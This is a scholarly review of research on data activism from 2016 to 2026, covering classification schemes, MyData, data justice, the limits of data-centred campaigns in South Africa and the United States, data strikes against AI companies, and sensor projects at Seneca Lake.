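The three schemes classify the same cases differently. Go Rando is a browser extension that picks a random Facebook reaction when the user clicks "Like", so that the company cannot tell how she feels. Reclaim Your Face is a campaign, begun in 2020, for a European Union ban on facial recognition in public spaces. In the table, "authors" marks a placement that Milan or her co-authors made, and "inferred" marks one that follows from their definitions.

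| Case | 2016: stance towards datafication | 2019: role of data, and who acts | 2024: tactic of resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message encryption | Reactive (authors) | Stakes, individual (inferred) | Self-defence, defensive (authors) |
| Go Rando | Reactive (inferred) | Stakes, individual (inferred) | Subversion, defensive (authors) |
| Air-quality mapping | Proactive (inferred) | Repertoire (authors), collective (inferred) | No clear place; nearest to literacy or advocacy campaigning (inferred) |
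| Reclaim Your Face | Reactive in aim but not in means (inferred) | Stakes, collective (inferred) | Advocacy campaigning, productive (authors) |

Only the 2016 scheme distinguishes activists who want more data collection from those who want less. It fits Reclaim Your Face poorly, because the campaign's supporters see a threat, as reactive activists do, but respond with a petition rather than the technical means in the definition.

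The campaign and air-quality mapping both fit easily on the 2019 grid. But encryption and Go Rando share a corner, even though encryption conceals data and Go Rando falsifies it.

Only the 2024 scheme separates those two, but it leaves out air-quality mapping because the people who do it are not resisting datafication. They might count as campaigners who document an injustice, but Milan had in mind injustices caused by data systems, not by factory pollution. The six tactics are therefore best understood as a finer division of one part of data activism. They cannot replace the other two schemes, and Milan does not propose that they should.

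A researcher could do quite well by recording both the 2016 stance and the 2019 role of data. Together they separate every pair of cases in the table except encryption and Go Rando, and they also distinguish the open-data campaigner from the opponent of fingerprinting.

### From activists to infrastructure

The 2025 reprint appears to be Milan's only publication on the concept in 2025 or 2026. According to an undated European Research Council biography, she was preparing a monograph on data activism for Sage. Her main research has moved to the systems that activists confront. In *Afterword* (Milan, 2024), she calls this subject "governance by data infrastructure", meaning that the state increasingly manages society through data systems, which brings private industry into the centre of government.

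That is the theme of DATAGOV, which the European Research Council is funding from 2025 to 2030. The team compares the European Union, Brazil, India and South Africa. The original plan on CORDIS covered biometrics, digital identity and health technology. The team had added education technology by the public launch in March 2026, according to the University of Amsterdam's *DATAGOV Kick-off at Framer Framed* (2026). Milan's 2024 essay also treats digital identity systems as the reason avoidance is so hard, since people cannot easily opt out of the system that proves who they are.

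Citizens are still involved in the project, but more as sources of knowledge than as activists. The plan includes participatory methods from citizen science, in which members of the public help do the research. The University of Amsterdam's *Governance by Data Infrastructure* (2026) announced that participants in a workshop the day before the launch would treat data from citizens' own experience as authoritative, "on par with institutional and technical expertise". Milan and van der Velden made a similar claim about activists' knowledge in 2016. DATAGOV takes this authority as a starting principle, so the team will still have to show when such data deserves it and what should happen when the data conflicts with the official record.

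## How other researchers used and tested the concept, 2018–2026

Miren Gutiérrez, who wrote the 2015 article with Milan, later wrote a book about the proactive form, *Data Activism and Social Change* (2018). She interviewed thirty activists, practitioners and researchers and observed more than forty organisations. In *Data by citizens for citizens*, a blog post about the book, she sorts the organisations by what they contribute. Skills transferrers lend expertise, as DataKind does by sending data scientists to work with non-governmental organisations. Catalysts, such as the Open Knowledge Foundation, sponsor projects. Journalism producers publish analysis that campaigners can use. "Proper data activists" gather evidence or mobilise people themselves. She calls these categories "not-so-neat", and the Spanish organisation Civio appears in two of them because it both builds tools and publishes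 journalism.

Forensic Architecture, a group that reconstructs human rights abuses, is one of the proper data activists. In March 2011 armed Libyan soldiers forced 72 people onto an inflatable boat, and only nine survived. The group combined ships' tracking signals, radar and other surveillance data to show that the boat could have been located and that callousness explained the failure to save the people on board. It depended on the kind of monitoring that reactive activists try to escape.

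Gutiérrez also lists five ways activists get data. They receive it from whistleblowers, use public data that is free or for sale, ask the public to send in reports, copy data from websites with software, or produce their own with surveys, drones and sensors. This list clearly places leaked data in the proactive form, which the 2015 article had not done for WikiLeaks.

InfoAmazonia is Milan's example of people who make their own data. Communities in the Brazilian Amazon installed a network of sensors that measure the level and quality of their water. A map displays the readings, and the system alerts residents when one falls outside the normal range. Milan and Gutiérrez used InfoAmazonia as the case study in a 2018 chapter on Latin America. According to the abstract on The Living Library, the project combines citizen participation with data analysis to generate news about the region. It therefore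 fits all four circles of their 2015 diagram better than Oil Change International's websites do.

Gutiérrez openly sympathises with the activists. She co-led one of the projects she describes, which tracked illegal fishing off West Africa, and she writes that activists get results even with flawed technology. Her best evidence for this is an independent evaluation of the Haiti earthquake map, which found that the map filled important gaps in information before the large aid organisations were operating. Most of her other examples show what activists made, and similar evaluations would be needed to determine its effects.

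### MyData and its business partners

The Finnish initiative MyData grew out of a working group at Open Knowledge Finland, an organisation that promotes open data. Its founders wanted to release personal data from the organisations that hold it, much as open data activists wanted to release government data. People would be able to get a copy of the data a shop or social media company holds about them, pass it to another service or delete it. Companies would build these services and could still use people's data if they agreed.

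Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein, in *The social imaginaries of data activism* (2019), draw on fieldwork from 2014 to 2018. They worked with developers in three research projects, helped to organise conferences and took part in a 450-member Facebook discussion group, though some of the activists refused to use Facebook. They describe two social imaginaries, meaning shared pictures of how society works and should work. In the technological imaginary, technology does harm when it serves the wrong interests, so the remedy is to build better infrastructure. In the socio-critical imaginary, new infrastructure may strengthen the system it was supposed to correct if it encourages people to share and sell more data.

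The two imaginaries conflict most clearly over the sale of personal data. Some MyData supporters reasoned that if data brokers could make money from people's data, those people should be able to as well. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein worry that privacy would then become a luxury, that poorer people would trade their data for housing or electricity, and that a disease might even become a source of income.

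The socio-critical imaginary came largely from the researchers. They recall feeling uncomfortable at early meetings, where the developers showed slide after slide of databases and data flows. In 2017 they and Valerie Peugeot of Orange Labs ran a conference track pointedly titled "Our Data". They suggested that users could decide together which data nobody may trade, or could pool their data in cooperatives. Their study is good evidence of a clash between developers and social scientists, but weaker evidence on whether MyData's other supporters disagreed among themselves.

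In *Data agency at stake*, Lehtiniemi and Haapoja (2019) analysed twelve keynote talks from MyData's 2016 conference and 750 anonymous audience messages. Speakers and audience broadly agreed that people should control their own data and that smaller firms should be able to compete with the companies that hoard it. They disagreed about whether participation means choosing between services in a fair market or having rights as a citizen. Lehtiniemi and Haapoja argue that the presence of companies favours the market version because that version is easier to use commercially.

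Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein classify MyData as proactive. Its work with companies is compatible with that label, since Milan and van der Velden allowed in 2016 that proactive activists might have partners in industry. However, Milan and van der Velden's definition requires both seeing data as an opportunity and using it for advocacy or social change. MyData clearly meets the first requirement, but someone who moves her health records to a better app is not using them for advocacy or social change.

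MyData is not reactive either, although it starts from a reactive complaint about the power of data collectors. Reactive activists try to prevent data collection, whereas MyData wants data to circulate more widely under different control. Redistributing control over data is a third response, which the two-part distinction has no term for. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein also seem to find the reactive side missing, because they end their proposals by defending the refusal to share data, arguing that collection can be harmful in itself.

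### Who takes part

The audience at the 2016 MyData conference consisted of entrepreneurs, technologists, researchers, privacy advocates and officials. Other researchers had already asked whether data activism reached anyone outside such groups.

For *Towards data justice?* (2016), Dencik, Hintz and Cable interviewed British activists about their response to the Snowden revelations. They chose people from large charities and small community groups who worked on other causes and did not look after their organisation's technology. This sample suited the question better than DATACTIVE's, which was full of people who already cared about data. The interviewees were ambivalent about technical resistance. Most opposition to surveillance still came from experts, who developed encryption tools or lobbied for better privacy law.

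Dencik and colleagues proposed data justice as a remedy. By this they meant treating surveillance as a question of social and economic justice, because data about people increasingly affects the opportunities open to them. An anti-poverty group would then have its own reason to care about data collection, even if it had no interest in encryption.

They also mention that WhatsApp introduced end-to-end encryption after the revelations. This makes it harder to measure the reactive form by counting the people who encrypt, because WhatsApp's users gained protection without doing anything.

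In *Living with Data* (2018), Helen Kennedy extends the objection to data activism as a whole. Her article appeared in a special issue of the journal *Krisis* that grew out of a DATACTIVE workshop. She argues that if nobody studies how ordinary people experience datafication, technical elites will decide what counts as a just use of data. She says activists should first find out what would help non-experts live better with data.

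Kennedy's own earlier findings could be awkward for activists. When she and her colleagues tried out social media analysis with city councils and museums, many participants were delighted by the charts and wanted more numbers. She acknowledges that this was a study of working life, but these people neither feared datafication nor wanted to use it against injustice, so neither form of data activism describes their attitude.

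Kennedy also responds to a 2017 talk in which Milan named three conditions for democratic agency: a critical awareness of injustice, grassroots data literacy and the ability to imagine alternatives. Kennedy asks what has to happen before people can acquire them. Milan partly answers this in her 2024 essay by emphasizing literacy and plain language. Plain language makes the experts' concerns easier to understand, but beginners may not share those concerns. At a Cryptoparty, the experts still choose what to teach, and a beginner might have preferred help with a benefits office that holds the wrong information about her.

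*Mapping the discursive landscape of data activism* (2024), a study of Twitter, offers a test of whether data activists form a shared movement. It combines computational analysis of posts about data activism with close reading of users' profiles, and reports two patterns. In one, community organisations and individual citizens challenged existing power structures and called for social change. The other was made up of academics, capitalists and policymakers, who already had influence.

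Both reactive and proactive activists can fall on either side of this division, because it depends on how much power people have rather than on whether they resist data collection or use data. The division supports the 2016 observation that data activism lacks a collective identity. However, the study's Twitter data are stronger evidence about who talks about data activism than about who practises it, because people who avoid surveillance may well avoid Twitter, and many who map their neighbourhood's problems never use the term.

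### When data weakens a campaign

In a separate interview study, Gutiérrez and Milan found that only a minority of data activists openly challenged the positivism of big data. Most adopted it and gave it "a social change twist", which Gutiérrez and Milan called the "original sin" of proactive data activism. This finding largely answers whether activists treat data differently from states and companies, a question Milan and van der Velden had left open.

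Andrus, Ghoshal and Dasgupta (2025), in *From Data Activism to Activism in a Time of Data-Centrism*, cite this finding and argue that data can disempower the activists who use it. They use "data-centrism" to mean treating data as the most reliable way to understand the world, often at the expense of experience and stories. They give the example of the activist Sarah T. Hamid, whose group was collecting data in a spreadsheet and became so obsessed with filling the blank cells that after a week the members had to ask themselves why they were doing it.

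Their fullest example comes from South Africa. The Social Justice Coalition, an activist organisation, wanted better sanitation in Khayelitsha, a township near Cape Town. It used information requests to find out what the city claimed to provide, and residents then recorded what was actually there. After city officials rejected the findings of this audit and a second one, the organisers tried to make the third too rigorous to attack. They had three days to collect and analyse the data before a public meeting with elected officials. Residents suggested political reasons for the poor service, but the available data could not easily support them, so the organisers largely set them aside until the analysis was over.

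A later guide from the Social Audit Network, a partnership of nine non-profit organisations, warns of a "data trap". If officials are determined to undermine the findings, no amount of data will satisfy them, and activists waste their effort by collecting more.

The audits did empower people in another way. Residents compared experiences with their neighbours and came to see the failures as a shared problem, and some gained confidence from having figures to support them. The case cannot show that the campaign would have done better without data, because the city might have dismissed personal testimony just as firmly. But the search for unassailable figures did push aside the residents' own explanations.

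Andrus and colleagues contrast this with two American campaigns. The Anti-Eviction Mapping Project in San Francisco used data to show that property speculators were exploiting a law meant for landlords who wanted to leave the rental market. But it also collects stories and openly discusses the drawbacks of relying on data alone. Stop the Sweeps, a Seattle group that opposes the clearing of homeless encampments, goes further by rejecting the city's data-driven account of homelessness and spreading first-hand accounts instead of compiling rival figures.

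Stop the Sweeps fits neither of Milan's original two forms of data activism, because both assume that activists respond to datafication with technology. It contests what the city does with data, but it neither tries to avoid data collection nor uses data for its cause. Andrus and colleagues say that it would not traditionally count as data activism. Milan's 2024 scheme could accommodate it as counter-imagination.

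The researchers chose the three campaigns because they relied on data to different degrees, and drew the first two mainly from published accounts. The comparison cannot show how common the data trap is, but it undermines the idea that activists gain power simply by learning to handle data. The South African organisers grew more skilled at handling it, and the officials still did not listen.

### From data strikes to a robot goose

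Computing researchers have applied both forms of data activism to AI systems. In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021) argue that because recommendation systems, search engines and image classifiers depend on data from the public, people can put pressure on a company by changing what they give it. They can withhold or delete their data (a data strike), supply misleading data so that the system learns badly (data poisoning), or help a competitor by giving it their data instead.

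A small data strike may have little effect, because models usually gain less from each additional batch of data. Strikers can do more damage by focusing on a narrow target, such as the recommendations for a single film genre. Deleting data also has less effect if the company keeps a model already trained on it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission prevented this in one case by forcing a company to delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

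Vincent and colleagues call data leverage a subset of data activism that includes both reactive and proactive forms. Data strikes and data poisoning use reactive techniques but can have a different purpose. Someone may install a tracking blocker only to avoid being tracked, whereas a data striker uses the same blocker to make the company give in to a demand.

They define the proactive form more narrowly than Milan does, limiting it to activists who directly influence software or databases, through open-source projects or cooperation with institutions. Milan and van der Velden also included people who gather and analyse data to denounce an injustice. Forensic Architecture's investigation of the boat would hardly qualify under this narrower definition, though it is among the clearest cases of proactive data activism in Gutiérrez's book.

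Many more people might take part in reactive data activism than the British interviews suggest. In *Data Leverage*, Vincent and colleagues cite a survey in which 30 per cent of respondents had already stopped or changed their use of a technology to protest against a company, and half were interested in doing so. But leaving a service does not always deprive the company of data. In a study of people who had left the dating app Grindr, only a minority of those who deleted the app tried to close their accounts or remove their data.

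Other computing researchers have built tools for a local campaign, which is clearly a proactive form of data activism. For *Repertoires of Contention*, Johnson-Zafiris, Marshall and colleagues (2026) worked with opponents of the Greenidge power plant on Seneca Lake in New York State. The plant burns gas to power bitcoin mining. Every day it draws about 140 million gallons of cold water from the lake and returns it warm.

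The state's environmental regulator repeatedly postponed a decision on the plant's air permit, saying it had to review some 4,000 public comments. Local activists asked the researchers to analyse them. The researchers had already obtained the comments through a freedom of information request, and they built a tool, DEC_Counts, to sort them. More than 98 per cent of the comments opposed the permit and less than 1 per cent supported it. A map of commenters who had agreed to disclose their location showed opposition around the lake and across the state. Most of the comments came through organised campaigns, so the figures measure how well opponents mobilised rather than local opinion. The analysis still made it harder for the regulator to blame the delay on the difficulty of reading the comments.

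The residents also suspected that the warm water was harming the lake. They had put their own temperature sensors in the outlet but would not reveal exactly where, partly because they feared tampering. Officials found the results easy to ignore. The researchers responded with SatHelper, which emails people satellite images of the lake's surface temperature, and GANDER, a small robot boat inside a hunter's decoy goose. In two hours in May 2023, GANDER took more than 4,000 usable readings. These differed from the satellite's readings in absolute terms but matched them on the extent of the warm plume.

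The regulator eventually refused the air permit, which Johnson-Zafiris and colleagues attribute partly to the public comments. Greenidge was still operating in September 2024 and was suing to block enforcement of the refusal. Regulators and litigants had ignored GANDER's data. The residents had wanted data strong enough to stop the mining, and the researchers concede that they could not supply it. The researchers see more lasting value in the expertise residents gained and the alliances they formed, much as the South African audits did more for the people who carried them out than for the argument with the city.

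Johnson-Zafiris and colleagues cite Milan and van der Velden but define data activism as the use of data for political action and social change, which leaves out the reactive form. Their definition therefore misses an overlap between the two forms at Seneca Lake. GANDER's disguise helps it avoid detection, as encryption and anonymity networks do for their users, but it protects a sensor so that the activists can go on collecting data. Andrus and colleagues cover both forms but divide the field into data-as-stakes and data-as-repertoire. Neither paper uses the words "reactive" and "proactive" to sort its cases.
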